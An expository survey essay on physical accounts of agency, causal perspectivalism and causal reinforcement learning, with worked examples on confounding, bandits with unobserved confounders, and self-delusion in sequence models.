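If the agent is at 310 kelvin and the world is at 300, a choice between two alternatives requires at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. A human brain uses about 20 joules per second, so the limit has no practical effect on people. It matters in principle because when the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible.

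Rovelli adapted the model from his earlier model of memory. In memory, the world leaves a lasting trace on the agent, as when light from a face alters a brain, whereas in agency the agent leaves a lasting trace on the world. Both require an initial imbalance for the trace to form and systems that approach equilibrium slowly for it to last. Both convert low entropy into macroscopic information. On this account, we remember the past and affect the future for the same reason, which is ultimately the low entropy of the early universe.

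The model's conditions for agency are very easy to meet. A hot stone that rolls into one of several cold puddles meets them, though it has no goal and cannot learn. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) classifies Rovelli's notion of agency as weak and Giulio Tononi's as strong, and proposes one in between.

The model also leaves out many artificial agents. Rovelli says that when a chess computer picks a move by its rules, the large-scale description already determines the move, and the choice itself produces no entropy. The same is true of a trained reinforcement-learning agent with a deterministic policy. Its choices still affect only the future, and explaining why requires looking at its memory and the devices that connect it to the world.

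### Causation from the agent's point of view

These proposals explain how a physical thing can count as an agent, but some philosophers go further and explain causation itself in terms of agents. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory, on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compared causation to colour. A tomato reflects the same wavelengths whether or not anybody looks at it, but an explanation of why those wavelengths count as red has to mention human eyes. Similarly, they thought, an explanation of why certain relations count as causal, and especially why they run in one direction, has to mention the ability to intervene.

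*Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) describes the dispute that followed. Critics objected that the theory makes causation depend on humans, so that there would be no causes without people, and different causes if people had been different. James Woodward, the leading critic, complained that Menzies and Price had not made clear what it means for people to "project" causation onto the world. In his view, agents can light a lamp by pressing a switch because they are exploiting a relation between the two that exists independently of anyone's perspective.

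Earthquakes are a hard case for the agency theory, since friction between continental plates causes them and nobody can move a plate. Menzies and Price answered that the situation resembles others that people can manipulate, such as a laboratory model of two plates. This allows for causes beyond human reach, but the theory then relies on a resemblance between the real plates and the model that does not depend on agents.

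In 2007, Price proposed a more careful version, causal perspectivalism. Agents like us know a good deal about the past and little about the future. When we deliberate, we therefore treat the past as fixed and our choice as open, and we ask what else would vary with the choice. According to Price, the difference between cause and effect comes from this situation. An agent that remembered what we call the future and deliberated about what we call the past would draw causal arrows in the opposite direction.

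Evans and colleagues add that an agent's perspective also depends on its physical capabilities. These affect which variables it can measure and change, how finely it can distinguish their values, and where it draws the line between the system and its surroundings. Humans share most of these constraints, so they agree about causes. Evans and colleagues argue that this agreement gives causal claims a kind of objectivity.

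The two sides are closer than they first appear. Woodward accepts that causal relations are relative to a choice of variables and a level of detail, but holds that they are objective once someone has made that choice. By 2017, Price had concluded that the two views were not very different.

Ismael and perspectivalists still disagree about the direction of causation. In *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* (2023), Ismael argues that the asymmetry is perfectly objective. Like Albert, she traces it to the low-entropy past, arguing that once we know the present large-scale state of the world, we learn nothing more about yesterday by finding out that someone is about to press a switch. A perspectivalist can accept this and reply that increasing entropy also gives agents their memories. On both views, all the agents we are ever likely to meet will agree about which way causation runs. The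 views differ over an imaginary agent for which entropy decreases, and no experiment described so far bears on that case.

### A machine that learns what its actions do

The charge that causation depends on humans would lose some of its force if a machine, described only in physical terms, could acquire a causal perspective of its own. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, set out to describe one. They accept Russell's view that causes have no place in the physics of a closed system, one that cannot interact with anything else. But they argue that only the universe as a whole is closed, because nothing can block gravity. Every smaller system is at least partly open, and the equations for open systems are irreversible. They therefore look for causal relations in open systems and define a causal agent by six features:

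1. It is open, finite and confined to a region of space and time.
2. It can stay in a stable state away from thermal equilibrium by drawing on a low-entropy source of energy, such as a battery.
3. It has sensors, whose physical state the outside world changes.
4. It has actuators, which can change physical states in the outside world.
5. It has a memory that can store sensor readings and actuator settings.
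6. It has a learning component, built from parts that dissipate energy, whose own state comes to represent the correlations between the two kinds of record.

The energy source matters because heat makes everything jiggle at random. A mechanical finger in thermal equilibrium with a switch would press and release it by accident and could not control it. A sensor is accurate only if it has less entropy than the unknown state it measures. A finite memory has to be cleared occasionally, which also takes low-entropy energy.

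Their example is a device that fires particles at a barrier. Suppose the barrier has a height of 2 in some unit of energy, and the device emits slow particles with energy 1 and fast ones with energy 3. A slow particle rolls back down to the device. A fast particle gets over the barrier, and an absorber on the far side captures it. At first, the device emits both kinds equally often.

An observer outside the device sees only heat and work. The absorber gains 3 units from half the emissions, or 1.5 units per emission on average, and whether a particle is slow or fast has an entropy of one bit. After a power supply has done work on the device, only 5% of the particles are fast. The absorber now gains 0.15 units per emission on average, and the entropy has fallen to about 0.29 bits. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise to compensate. This description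 is complete at its level of detail, and it contains no actions or causes.

Someone with access to the device's memory can describe the device differently. The actuator record a is 1 for a fast particle and 0 for a slow one. The sensor record s is 1 if a particle comes back and 0 if none does. Apart from occasional errors, s = 1 − a. Milburn and Shrapnel give the device a reward whenever a particle returns, which makes it a reinforcement-learning agent with one state and two actions. It learns that slow particles come back and starts to emit mostly slow ones.

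Milburn and Shrapnel extended the model with Peter Evans in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (2023), which gives a rule for the learning. If p is the probability of emitting a fast particle at one step, its value at the next step is

p × (1 − λ(1 − s)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the learning rate. A returning particle leaves p unchanged, and a lost one multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.1 and p starting at 0.5, p drops to 0.45 after the first loss and below 0.05 after the 22nd. The average energy lost per step falls exponentially with the number of fast particles emitted so far. It falls more slowly with time, because mistakes become rarer as the device improves. The first loss takes 2 emissions on average and the 22nd takes about 18.

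The extended version replaces the contrast between inside and outside with two objective levels of detail. The fine-grained description follows the random history of one device, while the coarse-grained description gives only the probabilities, which are the same for every device of that design. Two devices that each emit 20 particles at even odds have about one chance in a million of producing the same record, but both come to favour slow particles. According to *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, the causal relations the agent learns just are the internal settings this process produces.

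That claim is too strong for the device with the barrier, whose only setting is p. If half of the fast particles also came back, the causal relation would be different, but p would still fall towards zero. If the barrier were replaced by something that trapped slow particles and reflected fast ones, the rule would still lower the probability of a fast particle after every loss, so the device would end up emitting only slow particles and losing them all. The rule works in the original example because its designers knew in advance which kind of particle gets lost. The paper's more general account avoids this problem by using learning machines that predict the sensor record and correct their settings when the prediction is wrong. Those settings would have to be different in each of these three worlds.

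### Sensors, actuators and the cost of errors

In the model, actuators do work on the world, and the world does work on sensors. In a pinball machine, the spring-loaded plunger is an actuator. The player pulls it back, and it loses its stored energy when it launches the ball. A target is a sensor because the ball pushes in a small switch when it hits the target, and the switch gains energy.

Physicists describe the difference in terms of free energy, the part of a system's energy available to do work at a given temperature. An actuator starts in a high-energy state and loses free energy when it acts, while a sensor starts in a low-energy state and gains free energy when something triggers it. Both also lose some energy as heat, and the agent then has to return them to their starting states. Evans and colleagues include a battery in the model to keep this cycle going.

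This gives the agent a direction in time. Each actuator record comes from a process that runs down stored energy, each sensor record comes from a process driven by something else, and neither process runs backwards on its own. Evans and colleagues argue that the agent's deliberation has to run in the same direction as these processes, which is why it treats its emissions as causes and the returning particles as effects. Price had described an agent that knows the past and acts on the future, and the model is an attempt to show what such an agent could be built from.

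*Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* also proposes, as a thermodynamic principle of learning, that the agent makes the fewest errors when it dissipates the least power. The barrier illustrates this because each error sends 3 units of energy to the absorber and each success returns the particle. The device therefore loses 1.5 units per step if 50% of emissions are errors and 0.15 if 5% are.

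However, the barrier is a favourable case, because errors and energy losses are the same events by design. The 2020 device was rewarded for each returning particle, and the 2023 device is designed to minimise its energy use. If a device were rewarded for getting particles *over* the barrier, each success would use 3 units of energy and each failure would use none. A principle that also covers this device would have to count the energy dissipated inside the learning machine separately from the energy used on the task.

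### Does "actuator" already presuppose causation?

The third and fourth features in the definition use causal language. The world *changes* a sensor, and an actuator can *change* the world. If we need causation to define an actuator, the model can't explain what causation is, though it may explain how machines learn about causes.

The best reply is that the causal words are only shorthand. We can identify an actuator by the fall in its free energy when it interacts with something, and free energy is an ordinary thermodynamic quantity. Observers agree on that fall because they agree on whether a spring is compressed, even though they can disagree about which way energy passes between two colliding balls.

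The reply works less well against the objection from time reversal. In a reversed film of the pinball machine, the ball rolls back and compresses the plunger, so the actuator looks like a sensor. As with the colliding balls, only the heat shows which way the film should run. The direction in the model comes from the low-entropy state of its surroundings, which the model does not explain. The model reduces the direction of causation to the direction of thermodynamics, and this is an achievement only if the thermodynamic direction does not itself depend on causation.

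Free energy also does not show that the particle came back *because* it was slow. That conclusion requires the emissions to be independent of anything else that affects whether particles return. This is plausible because the device emits particles at random at the start, but it is still an assumption, like the independence of the noise terms in a structural causal model.

Menzies and Price faced a similar charge of circularity because their definition relies on "bringing about". They replied that people know from direct experience what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and can have this experience before they have any general concept of a cause. This reply seems hard to apply to a device that emits particles.

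The model is more convincing as an answer to the question of what role causal concepts have in cognition and what goals they serve. Woodward calls the study of this question the functional project, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The device with the barrier can use the correlation between s and a only if it can also tell which of the two it controls.

### Do agents with different hardware have different causes?

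*Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* accepts that the causal relations a machine learns depend on its hardware, and presents this dependence as a new demonstration of perspectivalism. Machines with the same hardware in the same environment learn the same causal relations.

Two devices can find different causal relations without contradicting each other. For example, a second device might emit particles with energies of 0.5 and 1.5. All of its particles would return, so it would find no relation between energy and return, while the original device finds a perfect one. Both results fit the rule that a particle returns if its energy is below 2, which each device has tested at only two energies. Evans and colleagues report that Ismael had earlier described the general situation as one in which the world has an invariant structure that agents divide into causes and effects according to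 their own limitations.

Differences in the choice of variables are equally harmless, and Woodward's view already allows for them. One agent may describe a gas by its temperature and another by the speeds of its molecules, and each can be right about the effects of its own variables.

Two agents would really conflict only if they used the same variables and drew the causal arrow between them in opposite directions. For that, the agents would need opposite thermodynamic directions, and different sensors or a different memory would not be enough. Every causal agent in the model needs a low-entropy source of energy, so agents that share an environment will share a thermodynamic direction. The perspectival part of causation is therefore the same for a person, a robot and a particle source, which answers the complaint that it depends on humans. It still depends on the existence of some kind of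 agent, and Woodward would reject that too.

### Does a thermostat qualify?

In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip is the sensor and the switch is the actuator. Milburn and Shrapnel give a thermostat as an example of a hard-wired reflex, the simplest way for measurements to determine actions. They assume that a causal agent has some kind of learning machine, which rules out the thermostat. The thermostat also keeps no record of what it has measured or done.

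A thermostat does not learn what its switch does. If we replace its heater with a cooler, it turns the cooler on when the room gets cold and leaves it on as the room gets colder. A learning agent would find out that the switch now has the opposite effect. Formal tests for whether a system is an agent use a similar idea. *Discovering Agents* contrasts a mouse, which would change its route if it knew the ice along it had become more slippery, with a rock that happens to block a pipe and would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

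The particle source with the 2023 learning rule also fails this test. Unlike the thermostat, it can adjust a probability, but it does so in the same direction even in a world where that makes things worse. It meets the six-part definition only if we count this adjustment as learning what its actions do. A machine that predicted its sensor records and corrected its mistakes would pass this test.

Rovelli has no reason to deny that the thermostat is an agent, since it resembles his example of a computer that controls a door. In an effective theory of agency, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether describing it as one is useful. To predict the room's temperature at noon, someone could treat the thermostat as an agent with a goal of 20 degrees, but the rule that the heating comes on below 20 would work just as well. Under either description, the thermostat works only because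 the heater warms the room, a fact that its designer knew but that nothing in the thermostat represents.

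## When an agent's action counts as an intervention

Because the particle source chose particles independently of the barrier's state, it could learn that slow particles come back. Suppose instead that a voltage surge sometimes raised the barrier and also made the source emit fast particles. Most of its fast particles would then come back, and the source would infer from its records that fast particles usually do, although one emitted at any other time would be lost. It would have learned something false about the effects of its actions, even though it had performed every action itself.

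*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a change to X made so that any change in Y can come about only through the change in X. Woodward's example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Lowering the air pressure would bring the reading down and make a storm more likely, but it would not be an intervention on the reading with respect to the storm, because the pressure affects the storm by a route that doesn't go through the reading. The definition doesn't mention people, so a natural process can meet it and a deliberate human action can fail to, though Woodward thinks that many voluntary actions do meet it.

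### When seeing and doing give the same probabilities

A reinforcement learner estimates P(s' | s, a) by counting what followed each action in each state. To choose well, it needs P(s' | s, do(a)). Let u stand for anything that the learner does not record. da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the average reward in the two cases as

E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s),

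where both sums run over the values of u. The same formulas hold for the next state in place of the reward. The only difference is the weight on each value of u. In the first formula, the action can be evidence about u. In the second it can't, because the intervention has removed the arrow from u to the action. The two averages are equal if the action gives no information about u once we know s, or if u has no effect on the reward. They normally differ when something unobserved drives both the action and the outcome.

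Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove a version that is easier to check. If the learner conditions on every direct cause of the action, the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal, regardless of which other variables are hidden. This follows from the truncated factorisation, which here drops the probability of the action given its direct causes. The conditional probability of s' given s and a is the probability of s, a and s' together divided by the probability of s and a together. If s contains all the direct causes of the action, the dropped factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if the stockroom agent orders on 20% of the days when stock is low, the 0.2 cancels, so dropping it makes no difference.

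Hidden variables can still affect the outcome. The number of customers affects tomorrow's stock but did not affect the stockroom agent's order, so the agent can treat it as chance.

### Why an agent can trust its own experience

An agent learning online tries actions in its environment and learns from the results. Schulte and Poupart argue that such an agent meets the condition automatically. When it learns, it can condition on the same inputs that its policy used to choose actions, including any memory of earlier observations. It therefore has access to everything that caused its actions, and the theorem applies.

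The argument also covers exploration, in which many agents choose actions at random a small fraction of the time, because a random number generator has no connection with the state of the shelves. It also covers agents that store old experience and reuse it after their policy has changed, because the old and new policies have the same inputs. It extends from rewards and transitions to Q(s, a), since the Bellman equation expresses Q in terms of them.

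Schulte and Poupart's main premise is that an agent is transparent to itself. Whether this is true of a program depends on what its designers have it store. If an agent chooses its actions using the last ten frames of a game but its learning rule uses only the latest frame, the other nine are unobserved causes of the action, and the equality can fail.

An agent can also learn safely from someone else if both can see the whole state. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, which first trained on games between Go masters, where the whole state is visible on the board. Their argument is convincing for learning the rules of the game but less so for predicting who wins. A strong player is more likely both to find a good move and to play well afterwards, and the player's strength is not visible on the board.

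An agent can't answer every causal question from online experience. Schulte and Poupart use ice hockey to distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. A player who has decided to pass can ask what would happen if she shot instead. She can answer this from her own past shots, because she learns nothing new about the situation from her decision. If she has shot and missed, she can ask whether another shot would have gone in. The miss is evidence about things she could not see, such as the goalkeeper's fitness, and she needs a structural causal model to use that evidence.

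### Two meanings of "causal"

Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, reach the opposite conclusion. They separate a real situation, in which an agent manipulates its surroundings, from the mathematics used to describe it. Causal relations have an order and a context, but probabilities have no such order, since P(X, Y) equals both P(X | Y)P(Y) and P(Y | X)P(X). They place the usual algorithms at the first of Pearl's levels, association, because these algorithms work only with such probabilities and averages. They compare association and intervention, the second level, to the integers under addition and under multiplication, where methods for solving equations with one operation do not work for the other. They suggest that a causal version of reinforcement learning would use P(s' | s, do(a)) in its Bellman equations.

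The two papers use "causal" differently. For Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina, a problem is causal if its mathematical formulation contains causal operations. For Schulte and Poupart, a probability is causal if it equals the result of an intervention, regardless of how it is written. Both conclusions can therefore be true. The ordinary and revised Bellman equations use different operations, but they give an online learner the same values.

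Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina's complaint about the notation is fair, since P(s' | s, a) does not indicate whether the actions in the data were the agent's own. But they go too far when they add that reinforcement learning can learn only from correlations. A statistician analysing a randomised drug trial also compares ordinary frequencies, and those frequencies measure the drug's effect because a coin flip decided who received it.

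### Learning from somebody who saw more

In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. The condition can fail if whoever produced the records saw things that are not in them. Schulte and Poupart work through an example in which a hockey coach learns from match data.

1. A player is healthy with probability 1/2, and so is the opposing goalkeeper. The data include where the player is but nothing about anyone's health.
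2. The player knows her own health. She shoots if and only if she is healthy and close to the goal.
3. A shot scores if and only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy.
4. The coach looks at the shots from close range. Every one came from a healthy player, so half of them went in.
5. The coach now tells every player who gets close to shoot. Half of them are injured and cannot score, so only a quarter of the shots go in.

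The coach's estimate is correct for the players who chose to shoot. Those who held back would have scored with probability 0, and the average over both groups is 1/4. More matches would only give a more precise estimate of 1/2.

The mistake also affects the coach's estimate of a whole policy's value. Suppose the coach considers having players shoot half the time when they are close. If a player doesn't shoot, her team keeps the puck near the goal with probability 1/2 and gets another chance. With the coach's figure of 1/2, the policy's value V satisfies V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3. With the correct figure of 1/4, V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6, and the coach expects twice as many goals as the team will score on average.

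Confounding can also make a good action look bad. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, experienced doctors give aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is seriously ill. Seriously ill patients do worse whatever the treatment, so the records make a helpful treatment look harmful. If doctors instead gave an expensive drug mainly to wealthy, well-nourished patients who would have recovered anyway, a useless drug would look helpful. A learner that knows only that its data are confounded therefore doesn't know in which direction to correct them. (Agents that imitate recorded behaviour face a related problem, since they may copy the right action but connect it with the wrong cue.)

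### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

An agent can also be ignorant of why it wants to do something. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. The problem is a bandit, meaning that the player makes one choice per round and the choice doesn't affect later rounds. The casino has found that sober gamblers go to machine 1 when the machines are not blinking and to machine 2 when they are, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. Gamblers are unaware of this. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning as follows.

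| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally likely. A gambler who follows their inclination wins with probability

(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15.

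The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so government inspectors test them by assigning gamblers to machines at random. Machine 1 then pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and machine 2 has the same probability. The casino passes the test, although its machines pay ordinary customers only 15% of the time.

Suppose a gambler notices which machine they are inclined to play before deciding. If they are inclined towards machine 1, they are either sober with the lights not blinking or drunk with the lights blinking. Machine 1 would then pay out with probability (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 and machine 2 with probability (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. If they are inclined towards machine 2, the figures are the same with the machines exchanged. The gambler should therefore always play the machine they are not inclined towards, which gives a 0.45 probability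 of winning. Knowing the whole table, whether they were drunk and whether the lights were blinking would not improve their chances, because that machine is the better one in all four situations.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four standard bandit algorithms on this problem, and none did better than choosing a machine by coin flip. One of them was Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws a rate from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. Such an algorithm overrides the gambler's inclination, so it correctly learns that each machine pays out 30% of the time. But this gives it no reason to prefer either machine, and it wins 15 percentage points less often than a player who uses the inclination. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*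 (2026) also points out.

The remedy is to choose the action a that maximises E[Y_a | X = x], where x is the machine the player is inclined towards and Y_a is the result they would get by playing a. This quantity is counterfactual because, for some players, a differs from what they were about to do. Experimenters normally can't measure such a quantity directly, but here they can, by stopping players just before they act, recording their inclinations and assigning machines at random among players with the same inclination. The causal version of Thompson sampling keeps a separate distribution for each pair of inclination and action.

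Recording the inclination also restores the equality. The final choice now depends only on the recorded inclination and a coin flip, so P(win | inclination, machine) is the same whether the player chose the machine or somebody assigned it. Experience of one's own actions is not always enough to learn their effects, because a gambler who simply follows their inclination cannot condition on what made them choose. Most programs have a list of inputs and no such hidden impulses, but the problem can return when a program acts on a person's suggestions. For instance, a system that advises doctors might do better if it knew what each doctor was about to prescribe.

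### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

Language models and other sequence models learn to predict what comes next in a record. A model trained on records of an expert at work can also act by predicting the expert's next action and carrying it out. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that this can create "delusions", in which the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task.

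In a simple example, only one of two switches, A and B, is live. The live switch lights a lamp 90% of the time, and the dead one never does. An expert who knows which switch is live presses it 99% of the time. The model learns from many records of the expert at work. A is live in half of them, but the records don't include which switch was live. The model then has to light a lamp itself when B is live.

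1. At the start, the model gives odds of 1 to 1 that A is live. It picks a switch at random and presses A.
2. The press becomes part of the sequence. In the training records, a press of A meant that A was probably live, so the model's odds rise to 99 to 1.
3. The lamp stays dark. That is ten times as likely if A is dead as if A is live, so the odds fall to 9.9 to 1.
4. The model predicts that the expert would press A again, with a probability of about 90%. If it does so and the lamp stays dark, the odds rise to about 98 to 1.

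Each failed press of A multiplies the odds that A is live by 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, so the model assigns a higher probability to A being live after each failure. Its predictions would be correct if the expert were pressing the switches, because the expert's presses depended on which switch was live. The model's first press did not depend on which switch was live, so it gave no evidence about A.

If the model treated its press as the intervention do(press A), the press would leave the odds at 1 to 1. The dark lamp would then lower them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, and the model would try B.

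This correction requires knowing which items in the sequence are the agent's own actions and how they relate causally to the rest. *Shaking the foundations* also explores training the model to distinguish actions from observations itself. The model learns to predict observations from what actually happened, and actions from a counterfactual signal, the action the expert would have taken at that point. If the records contain no hidden confounder, conditioning on the model's own actions does no harm. In this example, a label showing which switch was live would prevent the delusion. *Shaking the foundations* predicts that self-delusion would not significantly affect many practical domains.

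### Repairing confounded data

The hockey data, the doctors' records and the expert's switch presses all have the same structure, which researchers call a confounded decision process. A hidden variable u enters the equations for the action, the reward and the next state:

- action = f(s, u)
- reward = g(s, action, u)
- next state = h(s, action, u)

When a learner chooses its own actions, its policy replaces the first equation, so the hidden variable u no longer affects the action. A partially observable Markov decision process also has hidden variables, but they cause confounding only if whoever produced the data could respond to them.

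In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues treat the environment as a structural causal model and give the agent only partial knowledge of it, such as its causal graph. How much the agent can learn from other people's data depends on the graph and on whether the agent can experiment.

*Identification* means rewriting an interventional probability as a formula that contains only recorded quantities. The simplest case is the back-door formula,

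P(R | s, do(a)) = Σ P(R | s, a, z) P(z | s),

which is Cartwright's averaging rule applied within each state. It assumes that the graph is right, that the records include z, and that z accounts for all the confounding between the action and the reward. It also assumes that every action sometimes occurs at every value of z. In the hockey example, recording the players' health would not be enough, because injured players never shoot and the data contain no cases from which to estimate how often they would score. If a few of them did shoot, the formula would give 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, the correct answer.

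*Bounds* are useful when the records omit the confounder. Among players close to the goal, half shoot, and a quarter both shoot and score. If everybody shot, that quarter would still score. The half who held back might all have scored or all have missed, so the success rate if everybody shot is between 1/4 and 3/4. In the casino, the same reasoning puts the payout rate of each machine between 0.075 and 0.575. The method requires no assumptions about the confounder, but the reward must have a known minimum and maximum, and the records must describe the same environment in which the agent will act.

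Such bounds are often too wide to settle a decision, and they widen as the number of steps grows. Suppose the recorded actions match the policy under study half the time at each of ten steps. Then only one record in 1,024 matches it at all ten, so the records put almost no limit on how often the policy would succeed.

*Combining offline with online data* can narrow the range. The agent first learns what it can from the records and then experiments. If the records show that one action succeeds at most 25% of the time and another at least 30%, the agent never has to try the first. This assumes that the mechanisms have not changed since the records were made, and that experimenting is not too risky or expensive.

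Observational and experimental data together can determine the payout rate for playing against one's inclination, even when neither could alone. Gamblers observed on the casino floor won 15% of the time, while those in the inspectors' random trial won 30% of the time. Half of the people the inspectors sent to machine 2 were already inclined to play it, and they won 15% of the time. If z is the rate for the other half, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z, so z = 0.45. Gamblers therefore do better by playing against their inclination, and we can calculate this even though nobody recorded inclinations during the trial. The calculation works because there are only two machines. With three, the equation for each machine would have two unknowns, and solving it would require recording inclinations or knowing more about the causal graph.

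### Own acts, others' acts and natural events

Learners differ in whose interventions they can learn from. Psychologists contrast classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a bell predicts food, with instrumental conditioning, in which a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Woodward argues that an animal that could only watch would have no use for a notion of cause. A stable correlation supports good predictions whether one event causes the other or both have a common cause. The difference matters to an animal that wants to change something. Rats press a lever less as the chance of food with a press gets closer to the chance without one, and people's judgments of causal strength decline in a similar way.

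Gopnik's *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* follows Woodward in describing three grades of causal understanding. A first-person learner grasps only what follows from its own actions. A third-person learner also learns from the actions of others. An impersonal learner understands causal relations between events in which nobody acts, and can see that those relations would support an action. Gopnik places ordinary reinforcement learning in the first-person grade, as a narrow form of causal learning that links the agent's own actions to its rewards.

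Experiments with toddlers separate the second grade from the third. In one that Gopnik describes, two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against one block, which made a light come on, and against another, which did nothing. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car against the right block. Other two-year-olds saw the car move by itself with the same results. They looked towards the light when the car reached the block, so they had apparently learned to predict it, but they didn't push the car themselves. Children of about four could work out what to do from the correlation alone.

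Each grade covers more events than the one before, but also requires the learner to judge more carefully whether an event counts as an intervention. A first-person learner can usually condition on the causes of its own actions. A third-person learner that treats everything it sees others do as an intervention will make the hockey coach's mistake. An impersonal learner has to find events that satisfy Woodward's definition but that nobody arranged. If a book falls off a shelf onto a light switch and the lamp comes on, the fall is an intervention on the switch, provided that whatever dislodged the book had no other effect on the lamp. An agent that has learned only the probabilities of what follows its own presses cannot conclude from this that pressing the switch would also turn on the lamp.

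## Transition models, causal graphs and counterfactual models

An agent that learns from its own actions can store the results in several forms, and some contain much more causal knowledge than others. Suppose a robot operates a machine with a green button and a yellow button. Pressing the green button has an 80% chance of both starting a motor and turning on a light, and pressing the yellow button has a 30% chance of doing so. Otherwise, nothing happens. The robot earns a reward whenever the motor starts.

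| Form of knowledge | What the robot stores | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function or policy | A score for each button, or a rule for choosing one | Which button is better for earning the reward? | What else will happen if I press it? |
| Transition model | The probability of each next state after each button | How likely are the motor and the light to come on? | Would the motor start if somebody removed the bulb? |
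| Factored model with a causal graph | The direct causes of the motor and of the light, with probabilities | Would the motor start if somebody removed the bulb? | I pressed yellow and nothing happened. Would green have worked that time? |
| Structural causal model | An equation for each variable and the distribution of the noise | Would green have worked that time? | Anything about variables that the model omits |

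One can compute each form from the one below it in the table (a value function also requires the rewards), but usually not from the one above.

### Value functions and policies

A robot with a value function can choose well by predicting only its return. If it learned the values by pressing the buttons itself, they correctly compare the effects of its actions, so they are very limited causal knowledge. The robot cannot work out from the values what those effects are. For example, an action with a value of 5 might always earn 5, or it might earn 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The values also depend on the reward. If the owner starts rewarding the robot for saving electricity, it has to learn new values, because the old ones do not show how much electricity each button uses.

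A policy contains even less, since it leaves out how much better one action is than another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals that an agent must reach in the very next step. They prove that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals puts no limits on any transition probability. The green button is the better choice whether the two buttons work 80% and 30% of the time or 8% and 3% of the time. (Goals that take many steps are different, because a policy that achieves enough of them does determine the transition probabilities approximately.)

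### What a transition model leaves open

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation to the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) with a known bound on its error. A robot with such a model can plan for a new reward without further practice and predict the results of action sequences it has never tried. As long as nothing unrecorded influenced both the robot's choices and the machine, the model gives the effects of interventions, but only those carried out by the robot's own actions.

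The model does not determine how two parts of the state affect each other within one step. The motor and the light always come on together, and at least three ways of wiring the machine would produce this. The last two columns show what happens when the green button is pressed after somebody has tampered with the machine.

| Wiring | Causal graph | Motor starts with the bulb removed | Light comes on with the motor jammed |
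|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the motor turns on the light | Button → Motor → Light | 80% of the time | Never |
| The motor draws its current through the bulb | Button → Light → Motor | Never | 80% of the time |
| A relay turns on both | Button → Relay, Relay → Motor, Relay → Light | 80% of the time | 80% of the time |

All three wirings give the same transition probabilities in an unmodified machine, so the robot cannot find out which one it has by pressing buttons.

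The problem does not require perfect correlation. If X and Y are two parts of the next state, the rules of probability allow us to write

P(x', y' | s, a) = P(x' | s, a) × P(y' | x', s, a) = P(y' | s, a) × P(x' | y', s, a).

The first product looks like a model in which X causes Y, and the second like one in which Y causes X. Richens and colleagues note that almost all transition functions are compatible with both causal directions.

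A robot that could also remove the bulb would learn the answer, since its transition model would cover that action. Shorter time steps might also help. If a fast camera shows the motor starting before the light comes on, the motor is not drawing its current through the bulb. But a relay might switch on the motor before the light, so this order would not prove that the motor causes the light.

### Adding a graph over the state variables

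A factored model splits the state into variables and predicts each one from its direct causes:

P(s' | s, a) = the product of P(s'ᵢ | direct causes of s'ᵢ) over all the variables.

*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical design. For each possible arrow in the graph, the system learns a number that controls the probability of including it. A neural network then predicts each variable from the variables that have arrows into it.

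A factored model can be far smaller than a full transition table. Twenty on-off variables have about a million joint states, so the table for a single action has about a trillion entries. If each variable has three direct causes, the factored model needs only 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities per action.

The graph also covers interventions that the robot cannot perform. If a repairman removes the bulb, a robot that knows the wiring can drop the factor for the light, set the light to "off" and predict what the motor will do.

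The robot still has to find the right graph. This is easiest if every arrow runs from one time step to the next. Later events do not cause earlier ones, so the robot knows each arrow's direction. If it also observes the whole state, it can tell from the transition probabilities which earlier variables each later one depends on. The graph then adds no information to the transition model, but it is more convenient to use.

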